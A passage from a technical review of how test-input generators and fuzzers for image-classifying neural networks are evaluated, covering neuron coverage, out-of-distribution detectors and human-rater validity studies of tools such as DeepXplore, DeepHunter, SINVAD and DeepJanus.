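The large gaps for DeepXplore may also be due to group size. The validator rejected nearly all of DeepXplore's light and occlusion images for this network, so the accepted group was probably much smaller, and smaller groups of tests tend to activate fewer neurons. A better comparison uses the first 100 accepted and the first 100 rejected images for the same network. Coverage was 0.692 for the accepted images and 0.673 for the rejected ones, a difference of one neuron. Combining the two groups raised coverage to 0.808, so the rejected images activated some neurons that the accepted images had missed.

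These figures contradict the table, because the full set of accepted images cannot have activated only 20 neurons if the first 100 activated 36. The two results must come from different runs or settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both show an effect in the same direction, but the rise from 0.692 to 0.808 can't be taken as its typical size.

Across eight networks, three generators and four measures, there are 96 comparisons. Dola and colleagues report that the rejected images matched or outscored the accepted ones in 72% of them. DeepConcolic inflates this figure because it had no accepted images, so its rejected images could not score lower in any of its 32 comparisons. In the other 64, the rejected images matched or outscored the accepted ones 38 times (59%), with 27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. Six of DLFuzz's 11 were ties, and in five of those both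 groups scored zero.

The second headline figure has the same problem. Dola and colleagues report that rejected images raised total coverage by more than 10% in a quarter of the comparisons. Their tables contain 24 cases, exactly a quarter, in which total coverage was more than 10 percentage points above the figure for accepted images. Fifteen come from DeepConcolic, where the figure for accepted images was zero, nine come from DeepXplore, and none come from DLFuzz. Rejected images did inflate DeepXplore's coverage, mainly its k-multisection coverage. There was almost no inflation in ordinary neuron coverage on SVHN, because accepted and rejected DeepXplore images both reached 44.4% on the first network and 45.5% on the second.

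### Coverage and natural images

The reason that odd images can raise coverage lies in its definition. Adding a test never lowers neuron coverage, so for any two test sets

$$X \subseteq Y \implies f(X) \leq f(Y)$$

where $f$ is the coverage score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, call this property fundamental to any coverage measure, because new tests cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. An odd image therefore costs a test set nothing and may add a neuron. There is also plenty left to add. Pei and colleagues found that the complete MNIST test set, 10,000 real digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three MNIST networks at a threshold of 0.75. A search for new neurons therefore starts where thousands of ordinary digits have already failed to reach.

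In 2020, researchers tested whether searching for coverage makes images less natural. They took two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image until a network makes an error, and added a term that rewards an even spread of activation within a layer. They varied the weight on this term to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks. They measured naturalness with two automated scores from research on image-generating networks. One score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set covers many classes. The other measures the statistical distance between the altered images and the originals.

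The researchers found a strong positive link between coverage and naturalness in only one of 64 combinations of network, attack, activation threshold and score. As coverage rose, the distance from the original images tended to rise too, although many of the correlations were too weak to be significant. Coverage was also a poor guide to failures, since it had a strong positive link to the attack success rate in only two of 64 combinations. In a separate run on MNIST, the seeds contained all ten digits in equal numbers, but raising coverage by about 40% led to 45% of the network's outputs being the digit 8. The researchers found that DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool for driving systems, had generated many completely white images from road scenes, and that these images still had the original steering label.

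This supports the coverage recount with photographs and driving scenes instead of digits, and without DAIV. But no people rated these images either. The two scores describe sets of images, so they don't show which individual failures are false, and the added term is only one way of raising coverage. The naturalness measurements do not appear to have a direct replication. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates a different study, by Yan and colleagues, on coverage and the quality of networks.

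*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper that came before both of these studies, raised a related doubt. Coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into small cells, and the paper found adversarial examples throughout these cells but natural images in very few of them. It concludes that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. If this is right, a tool could drop the coverage term and find much the same failures.

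In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They shuffled the words in each of 100 test reviews to make two sets of nonsense copies, one as large as the real test set of 17,500 reviews and the other ten times as large. They then measured how much the real test set and each shuffled set added to the coverage that the training reviews had already reached. K-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 1.92% for the real reviews, 2.99% for the smaller shuffled set and 5.31% for the larger one. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 ranked the sets in the same order, with increases of 0.012%, 0.018% and 0.034%, but those differences amount to a handful of the network's 32,769 neurons.

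The larger set's lead is not surprising, since it had ten times as many tests. The smaller set is more informative, because it had the same number of tests as the real one and came from only 100 reviews. But some measures ranked the real reviews higher. K-multisection coverage with 10 sections was 3.69% for the smaller set and 7.68% for the real reviews, and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was also higher for the real reviews. A tester can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether scrambled text is a better test than real text by changing the number of sections from 10 to 100.

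Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and measures how widely a layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. It gave the real reviews 1,279.81, the larger shuffled set 132.99 and the smaller one 11.01. Kim and colleagues object that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They also dispute the assumption, on which the comparison of real and shuffled reviews depends, that a more diverse test set must always have higher coverage. Rewarding spread may not keep out invalid inputs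 either, since a strange image that pushes a neuron to an extreme output also increases the variance.

Dola and colleagues suggest changing the program under test instead of the score. They would put a detector for out-of-distribution inputs in front of the classifier and return an error for anything it rejects, much as a conventional program checks its inputs. Testers would then run the classifier only on accepted inputs and the detector on a wider range. Higher coverage of the two parts could again mean a more thorough test. The threshold matters even more in such a system. PixelCNN++ with the threshold from these experiments would have rejected every MNIST image that DLFuzz produced, including any that a person could easily read.

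## Out-of-distribution detectors applied to fuzzing tools

DeepHunter, a fuzzing tool that Dola and colleagues did not test, alters images with ordinary edits such as blurring and rotation. Its developers restricted these edits so that each picture should keep its meaning, and reported how often it did. A year later, four of the developers joined a study that applied out-of-distribution detectors to images generated this way.

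### How DeepHunter works

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented the tool of the same name, and *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) describes step by step how it works. DeepHunter starts with a queue of seed images that the network labels correctly. It picks an image from the queue, transforms it, and runs the network on the result, called a mutant. If the network's label changes, DeepHunter saves the mutant as a failing input. If the label stays the same but the mutant raises coverage, DeepHunter adds it to the queue for possible further changes. It discards all other mutants.

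One of its strategies for picking the next image favours those that it has seldom altered. Vekariya and colleagues, whose own fuzzer builds on DeepHunter, write the probability of picking image $s$ as

$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - g(s)/\gamma & \text{if } g(s) < (1 - p_{\min})\,\gamma \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of times the tool has altered $s$ and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the probability falls. A new image starts at 1, and no image drops below $p_{\min}$.

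The tool has eight transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move or distort the whole picture (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). The second four are affine transformations, and DeepHunter allows at most one of them between a seed and any of its descendants. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the changes that lead from the seed to a mutant and $A$ is the set of affine transformations, the rule is

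$$|\{i : t_i \in A\}| \leq 1$$

Xie and colleagues allow pixel value changes to repeat, but not affine transformations, because in their experience repeated affine transformations tend to produce invalid images. For instance, several small rotations in the same direction can add up to a large one, and a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9.

DeepHunter then assumes that the mutant keeps the label of its seed, and nothing in the loop tests the assumption.

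In a demonstration on LeNet-4, a small MNIST network, DeepHunter started from 500 seeds and ran for 2,000 rounds. It found 2,096 errors when guided by neuron coverage, 1,124 with k-multisection coverage, and 390 with no coverage guidance. The strategy for choosing seeds mattered about as much. Two strategies borrowed from the earlier tools TensorFuzz and DeepTest, which favour the newest images in the queue, found 680 and 677 errors with neuron coverage. Xie and colleagues treat higher counts as better performance, but their comparison doesn't count how many of the images a person could still read. The 2,096 errors also average about four per seed, so many of them are variations on the same digit.

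*Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, on the tool's website, includes a "3" that the network labelled correctly through 14 successive changes and then got wrong. By that point, dots surrounded the digit and formed something like a rectangle or a zero. The website presents this as an advantage of coverage guidance, since simple random changes would rarely produce such a picture. If people still read the picture as a 3, the error is a true failure, but it would still be reasonable for a model of the training data to reject the picture because of the dots.

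In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Xie and colleagues report that DeepHunter generated valid tests "by up to a 98% validity ratio". They count a test as valid if it has the same semantics as its seed, which for a digit is close to having the same label. The abstract gives only this highest ratio and no procedure for judging semantics.

### A fault in the network or a gap in its training

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, asked whether the thousands of errors that testing tools report are meaningful. Their experiments covered 42 networks, 451 configurations and 1.2 million test inputs. They first compared how well five out-of-distribution detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar data. They then used the best detector to examine images generated with eight transformations and six coverage criteria. Some transformations and criteria tended to push the search outside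 the training distribution, while others tended to do the opposite.

Out-of-distribution detectors contribute to the question of validity mainly by distinguishing two kinds of error. Some errors are due to the quality of the model, while others come from outliers that the current model can't handle because it lacked the training data. This distinction helps developers decide how to fix an error. If a traffic sign classifier trained only on clear-weather pictures misreads a sign in clear weather, the developers should look for a fault in the network or in how they trained it, because the training data already covered such cases. If it misreads a sign in light fog, they should probably collect pictures of signs in fog.

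A picture of a road sign in fog is still a valid input if drivers can read the sign. Misclassifying it is a real failure, and an important one if cars will use the classifier in fog. If the fog hides the sign completely, the input is invalid because no label is correct. An out-of-distribution detector may reject both pictures because neither resembles the training data. The share of errors that it marks as out-of-distribution therefore includes both invalid inputs and real failures that developers need to know about.

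*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a short follow-up, drops this distinction and describes errors outside the distribution as irrelevant to the system's task. A picture of a shirt is irrelevant to a digit classifier, but the follow-up measures only distance from the training data, and the sign in fog is relevant by any ordinary standard. Retraining on out-of-distribution errors alone did make the networks less accurate on other errors, which suggests that missing data does not fully explain the out-of-distribution errors.

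### What the detector removed

The follow-up gives counts for two networks, a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST and a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. Berend used Outlier Exposure, which usually trains a classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when given unrelated images. The detector then treats an image as foreign if the classifier has low confidence in every class. Berend chose this detector with the usual test on foreign datasets. Dola and colleagues used such a test to set their threshold, but Berend set the threshold from the training data alone. An image counts as out of distribution if its score is beyond the 99th percentile of the training scores, so about 1% of the training images would fail the check, which gives a baseline for reading the results.

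The detector also ran inside the fuzzing loop. A mutant that the network still labelled correctly joined the queue only if it raised coverage and the detector classified it as in-distribution. The detector screened the mislabelled mutants too.

| Dataset | Coverage criterion | Errors without the detector | Errors with the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55.44% |
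| CIFAR-10 | k-multisection | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.76% |
| MNIST | neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 12.77% |
| MNIST | k-multisection | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.72% |

The follow-up's headline result is that the technique can filter "up to" 55.44% of errors. That figure comes from one of four combinations of dataset and criterion, and the reductions for the other three are between 7.72% and 12.77%. The headline could easily give a tester the mistaken impression that half of all fuzzing errors lie outside the distribution.

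Berend attributes the difference between the criteria to k-multisection coverage being more fine-grained. This is plausible, because an image can reach a new section without pushing any neuron beyond its range on the training data, so the search can progress with fairly normal images. Neuron coverage requires activating neurons that no image has yet activated, which may soon take strange images. The queue sizes on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation, as k-multisection coverage retained 59,255 correctly labelled mutants and neuron coverage only 1,113.

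Neuron coverage produced the most errors and also lost the most when the detector was applied. On CIFAR-10, it found 6.7 times as many errors as k-multisection coverage before the detector was applied and 3.3 times as many afterward. On MNIST, the ratio fell only from 5.1 to 4.9.

The reductions in the last column of the table combine errors that the detector rejected with errors that the search missed because the detector changed its path, and the published counts can't separate the two. Berend presents the column as the share of test cases that the detector declared out of distribution. But the same experiment also counted correctly labelled mutants, and for MNIST with k-multisection coverage their number rose from 16,370 to 16,413 with the detector. A filter applied to a fixed set of images can only lower the count, so the counts with and without the detector must come from separate runs,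 or at least from searches that took different paths. When the detector is in use, the queue holds different images, and the search may never reach errors that it found before.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence have a more general problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they confuse high uncertainty with being out of distribution. A model that separates cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane as one of them if the picture contains the features it uses to tell the two animals apart. The paper argues that refinements such as outlier exposure do not fix this, because the detector still does not measure what its users want to know.

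When a detector based on confidence wrongly rejects valid images, they are likely to be the ones that matter most for testing. A failing input is often one where the network gives two classes similar scores. For example, the detector may reject an ordinary photograph of a cat as out-of-distribution because the network scores "cat" and "dog" almost equally. Nobody looked at the rejected images in Berend's experiment, so it is unknown how often this happened. Berend concedes that for out-of-distribution detection "there is no perfect ground truth".

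### Setting the shares beside DeepHunter's 98%

Berend associates DeepHunter with the k-multisection coverage criterion. Under that criterion, roughly 90% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 92% on MNIST passed the detector. Under neuron coverage, which DeepHunter also supports, the figures are 45% and 87%. All four are below 98%, and the 45% is less than half of it.

Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of validity. DeepHunter's ratio is based on whether an image keeps its meaning, and most of the tool's eight transformations preserve meaning while changing the image's statistics. A noisy or very bright photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so it is valid by DeepHunter's definition, but an out-of-distribution detector may well reject it.

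The figures also have different denominators. The 98% covers all the tests that DeepHunter's transformations generate, while Berend's shares cover only the tests that made the network err. Invalid images are likely to be more common among errors, because a network can't be expected to keep its original answer for a picture that no longer shows the original object. Berend's CIFAR-10 run with k-multisection coverage and no detector kept 59,255 correctly labelled mutants and 3,656 errors, or 62,911 tests in all. If 2% of those tests (about 1,260) were invalid and all of the invalid ones were errors, just over a third of the errors would be false, even though 98% of the tests were valid. This is an extreme case that combines two different experiments, and the real share may be much lower. But a validity ratio for all generated tests gives little information about the failures, which are what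 a tester has to examine.

The 42% rejection rate from Dola and colleagues' validator doesn't help us choose between the two figures, because it was measured on other generators' output and includes images that the networks labelled correctly.

### What recent fuzzing papers count

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the 2025 survey, reviews 89 papers from a search covering October 2017 to April 2025. It defines an inference error as a deviation from the expected outcome for an input "under specific task specifications and operational conditions". Taken literally, this excludes errors on a digit image reduced to noise, since no task specification covers such an input. But the typical workflow the survey describes has no step for checking whether inputs fall within the specification. Testers sample seeds, mutate them, and use coverage to decide which ones to mutate next, until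 they reach a coverage target or run out of computing time. They then trim the test suite according to how much each input adds to coverage, and recent projects commonly reuse the trimmed suite as seeds for another round. If the suite contains a mutant whose label is no longer correct, the wrong label may carry over into the next round.

The survey also finds that researchers evaluate these methods in many different ways and calls for more standard benchmarks. Error counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even without considering how many of the errors come from valid inputs.

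Vekariya and colleagues' *FuzzInsight* (2026) shows that the basic way of counting failures has changed little. They acknowledge that fuzzing risks altering images too heavily, but they counted every misclassified mutant as a corner case in all 84 of their configurations. These combined three ways of picking seeds with seven coverage criteria on four datasets, and each ran for 15,000 rounds.

Four of the seven criteria reward distance from the training data. One of them, likelihood-based surprise coverage, scores an image as

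$$\text{LSC}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

where $\hat{f}(x)$ estimates how densely the training images cluster around $x$ in the network's final layer. The fuzzer keeps a correctly labelled mutant if its score is higher than its parent's, which means that the mutant has moved into a sparser region. Berend's loop does almost the reverse, because it throws out correctly labelled mutants that stray too far. So one fuzzer treats unfamiliarity as a reason to keep an image and the other as a reason to drop it.

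Vekariya and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that real inputs will inevitably vary in ways the training data did not. This is reasonable for the sign in light fog, and a fuzzer that stayed within the distribution might never generate such an image. But the score keeps rising as the fog thickens, and nothing in it shows the point at which the sign disappears.

The same weakness affects seed queue utilization, the paper's measure of how well a fuzzer uses its seeds. This is the share of original seeds that led to at least one corner case, and a seed counts as used even if its only corner case is a blank picture. The paper's own strategy, which skips any seed that the fuzzer has altered more than 100 times, averaged 77.58%, against 64.61% for DeepHunter's and 6.99% for TensorFuzz's. Spreading the changes evenly may well uncover more kinds of failure, but it also gives each seed more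 chances to become unreadable, and either effect would raise utilization.

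## Human raters as judge

A detector can measure how far an image lies from the training data, but only a person can judge whether it still shows a digit. Neither Dola and colleagues nor Berend used human raters, but Riccio and Tonella paid 220 people to assess the output of five generators.

### Two crowd workers for each image

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus until each had produced 100 failing inputs for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. They also collected 20 for ImageNet from every tool except DeepJanus, which they left out because they found no good way to describe photographs as curves. This gave 1,080 images in total. To save computing time, they started every digit search from the class "5" and every ImageNet search from "pizza". They set no time limit because they wanted to measure the quality of the images, not the speed of the tools.

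Riccio and Tonella had to change some of the tools first. DeepXplore looks for disagreements among several networks, and they altered it to look for a mistake by one. SINVAD had no model of ImageNet photographs, so they gave it BigGAN, the image-generating network that Feature Perturbations also uses. They also applied DeepJanus's curve tracing, designed for MNIST digits, to the house numbers in SVHN. For each dataset, all the tools tested the same trained classifier: a small LeNet for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for SVHN, and VGG16, a much larger network, for ImageNet.

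The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Riccio and Tonella accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%, and they put one image with an obvious answer in every survey to catch inattentive workers. Each of the 110 surveys held about ten generated images and went to two workers. For a digit, workers could pick 0 to 9 or say that the picture was not a handwritten digit (or, for SVHN, not a house number). For an ImageNet picture, they chose between the expected class, the class the network had output, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

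An image counted as valid if both workers chose a class, and as invalid if both said it was outside the domain. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the share of the remaining images that workers judged valid.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% (75 of 93) | 77% (52 of 68) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| DLFuzz | 100% (99 of 99) | 96% (70 of 73) | 100% (20 of 20) |
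| SINVAD | 100% (96 of 96) | 90% (67 of 74) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% (93 of 94) | 81% (61 of 75) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| DeepJanus | 100% (96 of 96) | 61% (46 of 76) | not run |

(The percentages are the published ones. For DeepXplore and SINVAD on SVHN, the counts round to 76% and 91%.)

In total, the workers agreed on 914 images and judged 95 of them invalid, or about 10%. This is far below the 42% that Dola and colleagues' validator rejected, although that figure came from different images. Most of the invalid images came from two groups, with 36 from DeepXplore and 30 from DeepJanus's house numbers. Workers judged 29 of the other 657 images invalid, or 4%.

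The study discarded 166 of the 1,080 images because the two workers disagreed on them, and 134 of those were house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Depending on whether all the discarded images were valid or all were invalid, the overall share of invalid images would be between 9% and 24%, and the share for SVHN between 14% and 41%. Riccio and Tonella think SVHN was hard for people because it shows complicated scenes at low resolution. That is probably right, but their surveys did not include unaltered house numbers, so nobody knows how many of those the workers would have rejected too.

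SINVAD's 60% on ImageNet has the weakest basis of any figure in the table. Of its 20 images, both workers accepted six, both rejected four, and they disagreed on the other ten.

### What made the images unrecognisable

DeepXplore and DLFuzz both change pixels, but workers rejected 20% of DeepXplore's images (36 of 181) and under 2% of DLFuzz's (3 of 192). Riccio and Tonella attribute the difference to the amount of change. DLFuzz adds noise so faint that the digit underneath stays legible. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' inspection of DLFuzz's output. DeepXplore corrupts many pixels at once, as in the digits its light setting washed out. Riccio and Tonella suggest such tools should stop altering an image once its total distance from the seed passes a limit.

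They blame gaps in the latent space for the invalid inputs from tools that search inside a generative model. Two nearby latent vectors can both give good pictures while a vector between them gives a jumble. They add that SINVAD lets its values go outside the range the model produced during training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them within it. The ImageNet results support this. Both tools used BigGAN, but both workers accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations and only six of the 20 from SINVAD.

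Maryam and colleagues also searched BigGAN's latent vectors for pizza images, but they clamped the values, moving any number outside the training range back to its edge. Two workers per image accepted 86 of 99 failing pizza images when the search took large steps, and 77 of 87 when it took small ones. Their search method and classifier differed from those in the earlier study, so clamping may not fully explain these acceptance rates, though they report that preliminary experiments showed it to be essential for validity. Restricting the values does not guarantee validity, however. On SVHN, workers accepted a smaller share of images from Feature Perturbations, which restricts its values, than from SINVAD, which does not.

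DeepJanus does poorly on SVHN for a simpler reason. Its curve tracing suits a white digit on a black background, but it reduces a colour photograph of a house number to black and white contours. Workers accepted all 96 MNIST digits on which they agreed, but only 46 of 76 house numbers. The same method can therefore be among the best or the worst, depending on whether its designers have a good description of the input to work from.

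Riccio and Tonella inferred these causes from the images and from how the tools work. They did not switch one feature of a tool on and off to measure its effect.

### Four volunteers and a third vote

In 2024, Zhang, Keung and colleagues, in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked four volunteers to judge images generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD. The researchers chose 100 random seeds from each of two datasets and ran DeepXplore separately with its occlusion, light and blackout settings, which gave 500 images per dataset. Two volunteers judged each image. If they disagreed, a third cast the deciding vote, so no images were discarded.

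The two datasets were MNIST and about 107,000 windshield pictures from Udacity's self-driving car challenge, each labeled with the steering angle that the human driver applied. The network tested on the driving pictures was DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that outputs a steering angle instead of a class. Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy as 99.1%, but this is one minus the mean squared error, not the share of angles it got right.

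| Generator and setting | MNIST, judged valid | Udacity, judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 96% | 100% |
| DeepXplore, light | 99% | 75% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 80% | 100% |
| DLFuzz | 92% | 100% |
| SINVAD | 52% | 0% |

Volunteers judged 206 of the 1,000 images invalid, and 148 of those came from SINVAD. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which change pixels, produced 58 invalid images out of 800, or 7%. In the crowd study, the same two tools produced 39 invalid images out of 373, or 10%, so the two groups of raters roughly agree.

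The studies agree less on which DeepXplore setting produces the most invalid inputs. Riccio and Tonella singled out the light setting, but Zhang's volunteers accepted 99 of its 100 MNIST images and had more trouble with blackout, possibly because black squares can erase parts of a thin pen stroke. The order reversed on road scenes, where a few tiny squares hide little of the road but a large change in light can hide all of it. The uneven rejection rates in Dola and colleagues' experiment suggest that how much DeepXplore brightens an image also depends on the network being tested.

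The Udacity question also set a different standard from the MNIST one. For a digit, volunteers named the class, or said that the picture was not a digit or showed a number outside the list, such as 11. For a road, they judged whether a camera was likely to capture such a picture in real driving, for example whether they could see the road clearly and steer with confidence. That question is partly about realism, which Riccio and Tonella deliberately kept separate from validity. A driver might recognise the road in an oddly lit picture and still say that no camera would have taken it.

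SINVAD's score of zero can't be due to the wording alone, because Zhang and colleagues found its images excessively blurred. But Kang and colleagues, who developed SINVAD, had tried it only on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. Using it on road scenes requires training a new generative model, and a simple autoencoder reproduces detailed pictures badly. When Maryam and colleagues rebuilt 100 ImageNet pictures of teddy bears with their autoencoder, the classifier recognised only 14 of them, before any search began. The 0% probably reflects the quality of the road-scene model more than SINVAD's search method.

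### SINVAD at 100% and at 52%

The two studies conflict most over SINVAD's MNIST digits. The crowd workers accepted every digit they agreed on, while the volunteers accepted 52 out of 100. How the studies treated disagreements explains almost none of the gap, because Riccio and Tonella discarded only four of SINVAD's MNIST images. Counting all four as invalid would still leave 96% accepted.

The wording of the question probably also explains little. Both surveys offered the ten digits and an option for pictures that show no digit. The volunteers could also choose an option for numbers outside the list, but it would rarely apply to a single blurred shape. Neither survey asked how sure people were, although Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity requires confidence. A worker who sees something halfway between a 4 and a 9 can pick either one. Under the rule as Riccio and Tonella describe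 it, the image counts as valid even if the other worker picks the other digit. This leniency matters especially for SINVAD, because Kang and colleagues wanted images whose class is "unclear even to humans".

The number of raters may have had some effect. Each crowd worker saw about ten generated images, so one strict or careless person could hardly move the total. Four volunteers judged 1,000 images, and each image was judged at least twice, so each volunteer made about 500 judgements if they shared the work evenly. If two of them were strict about blurred digits, SINVAD's share could fall a lot. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the third vote was needed, which would have shown how often the volunteers disagreed.

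The seeds differed too. A 5 looks similar to several other digits, such as 3, 6 and 8, so a search that starts from a 5 can reach a different label by producing another well-formed digit. Random seeds include digits that don't resemble others as closely. Kang and colleagues found that SINVAD succeeded much more often with some pairs of digits than with others, and a search that has to change the image more has more chances to produce a blurred one. Nobody has measured validity separately for each digit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

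The search settings are a stronger candidate. Kang and colleagues describe two ways of moving through the latent space. One changes a single number in the vector at a time. The other, the genetic algorithm, starts by adding random noise to all 400 numbers at once. Riccio and Tonella describe SINVAD as working in the first way, while Zhang and colleagues say only that it makes "feature-level perturbations". The two methods can take steps of very different sizes. If the noise $\epsilon$ on each number has a standard deviation of 1, and a typical latent vector $z$ comes from the distribution towards which training pushes an autoencoder, then

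$$\|\epsilon\| \approx \sqrt{400} = 20, \qquad \|z\| \approx 20, \qquad \|z + \epsilon\| \approx \sqrt{800} \approx 28$$

The altered vector is then well outside the region the decoder saw in training, where lengths cluster around 20. Changing one number moves the vector by about 1. This calculation overstates the difference if the decoder ignores many of the 400 numbers, as decoders often do. But two research groups could both run SINVAD correctly and still get pictures of very different quality.

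The network under test probably mattered too. Riccio and Tonella tested a LeNet with two convolutional layers, and Zhang and colleagues tested a deeper network, with 99.37% accuracy, from the SINVAD project. A search has to change a digit more to make a better classifier misclassify it.

A third experiment helps to separate the effect of the raters from that of the search and classifier. Maryam and colleagues, who include Riccio, used SINVAD's MNIST autoencoder and a classifier from the SINVAD project, but their own search. Their rating procedure was close to that of the earlier crowd study, with two Mechanical Turk workers per image and an attention check. With the larger step size, workers accepted 73 of 99 failing digits, or 74%, compared with 96 of 100 in the earlier study. Both totals include images on which the workers disagreed. With nearly the same rating method, the share fell by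 22 points when the search and the classifier changed. This suggests that much of the gap between 100% and 52% comes from how each group ran the tool. Maryam and colleagues also clamped the latent values, and a search without clamping might well have done worse.

### Better networks fail on worse pictures

The rater study in the 2020 DeepJanus paper directly measured the effect of the classifier. Riccio and Tonella trained two MNIST networks on the same data and with the same settings except for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. One network reached 99.11% accuracy and the other 84.34%. They ran DeepJanus on both networks, once for each digit class, and kept the images that the networks misclassified.

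For each network and digit, they sorted the failing images by distance from the same digit in a computer font that resembles handwriting, split the list into nine equal parts and drew one image at random from each, so that raters would not see only the easiest cases. This gave 90 images per network. Twenty crowd workers each saw nine images, from both networks in random order. They named the digit and rated their confidence from -2 (not at all) to 2 (very confident).

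The survey offered no option for pictures that show no digit. An image counted as valid only if the worker named the digit of its seed, so a clear 6 made from a 5 would count as invalid here but as valid with a changed label in the later crowd study.

| Network under test | Failing digits judged invalid | Workers' mean confidence on the valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| 99.11% accuracy | 21 of 90 (23%) | 0.46 |
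| 84.34% accuracy | 8 of 90 (9%) | 1.52 |

The difference in invalid images is statistically significant (p = 0.014). The confidence ratings suggest that the real difference may be larger. Workers named the right digit for 69 of the better network's failing images, but on average their confidence was about halfway between "borderline" and "quite confident". If a valid image had to be labeled confidently, some of those 69 would be invalid. In a second survey, two workers compared each pair of failing digits, one from each network. Both found the weaker network's digit easier to read in 77 pairs and the better network's digit easier in four.

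The driving test gave the same result without raters judging validity. The American highway guidelines that DeepJanus's developers used as their standard recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. The well-trained driving system left its lane on 142 of the generated roads, and only one of those met that minimum, by less than half a foot. The poorly trained system failed on 229 roads, of which 56 met the minimum.

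One would expect this from the way generators count failures. Suppose that a share $v$ of the altered images are still readable as the seed's digit, that the network gets a share $e$ of those wrong, and that its output differs from the seed's label on a share $q$ of the rest. Then the proportion of failures that are false is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,q}{(1-v)\,q + v\,e}$$

Improving the network lowers $e$ but does little to $q$, because training won't make a network output 5 for a picture that no longer shows a 5. If 2% of the altered images are unreadable and $q$ is 90%, about 10% of the failures are false when the error rate on readable digits is 16%, and about 65% are false when it is 1%. The measured gap, 9% against 23%, was smaller. This is not surprising, because DeepJanus looks for failures close to images the network handles correctly, rather than drawing altered digits at random, and many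 of those failures are still readable.

The share of failures that come from invalid inputs therefore depends on both the generator and the network it tests. Riccio and Tonella's later comparison of five tools is sound in this respect because all the tools were tested on the same classifier for each dataset, but shares from different papers are not comparable.

### How much weight the shares can bear

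The three studies turned individual opinions into shares in different ways, and the method alone can move the result. Take a group of doubtful images, each of which 70% of people would accept as valid. With one rater per image, as in the DeepJanus survey, the expected valid share is 70%. If $p$ is the probability that a person accepts an image, the other two rules give

$$\text{third vote: } p^2(3 - 2p) \approx 78\%, \qquad \text{discard: } \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} \approx 84\%$$

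Discarding would also remove 42% of the images. So the rule in Riccio and Tonella's crowd study biases the results towards the more common verdict, most strongly where the images are hardest to read. Counting individual answers partly undoes this bias. For DeepXplore on SVHN, 68% of all answers were "valid", compared with the published 77%. Across all 1,080 images, 16% of the answers were "invalid", compared with 10% of the images on which both workers agreed.

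More raters per image would help with doubtful pictures. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), which deals with ambiguous photographs, used 19 ratings for each pair of image and label in its first task and 14 in its second, enough to sort the pairs into a clear yes, a clear no, and ambiguous. With only two raters, a disagreement could come from an ambiguous image or a careless answer. Studies in this field often use two anyway. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), for example, two independent people labelled the industrial dataset.

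The ImageNet figures are especially uncertain because the samples were small. If six out of ten images are valid, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 26% to 88%. DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations had perfect scores, but on only 20 images each, so their true shares could plausibly be as low as 83%. On SVHN, where the samples were larger, DLFuzz had a statistically significant lead over DeepXplore, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus, but not over SINVAD.

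All the ImageNet images in the crowd study also started from one class, pizza, which may be an easy one because a pizza is still recognizable when its toppings run together. A misplaced eye soon makes a teddy bear look wrong. Maryam and colleagues tested both classes with three types of generative model. With small steps, workers accepted 99%, 89% and 92% of the failing pizza images, and 92%, 74% and 79% of the failing teddy bears. The differences were less consistent with large steps. Using 20 images from each of several classes would have been more informative about ImageNet than using 20 pizza images.

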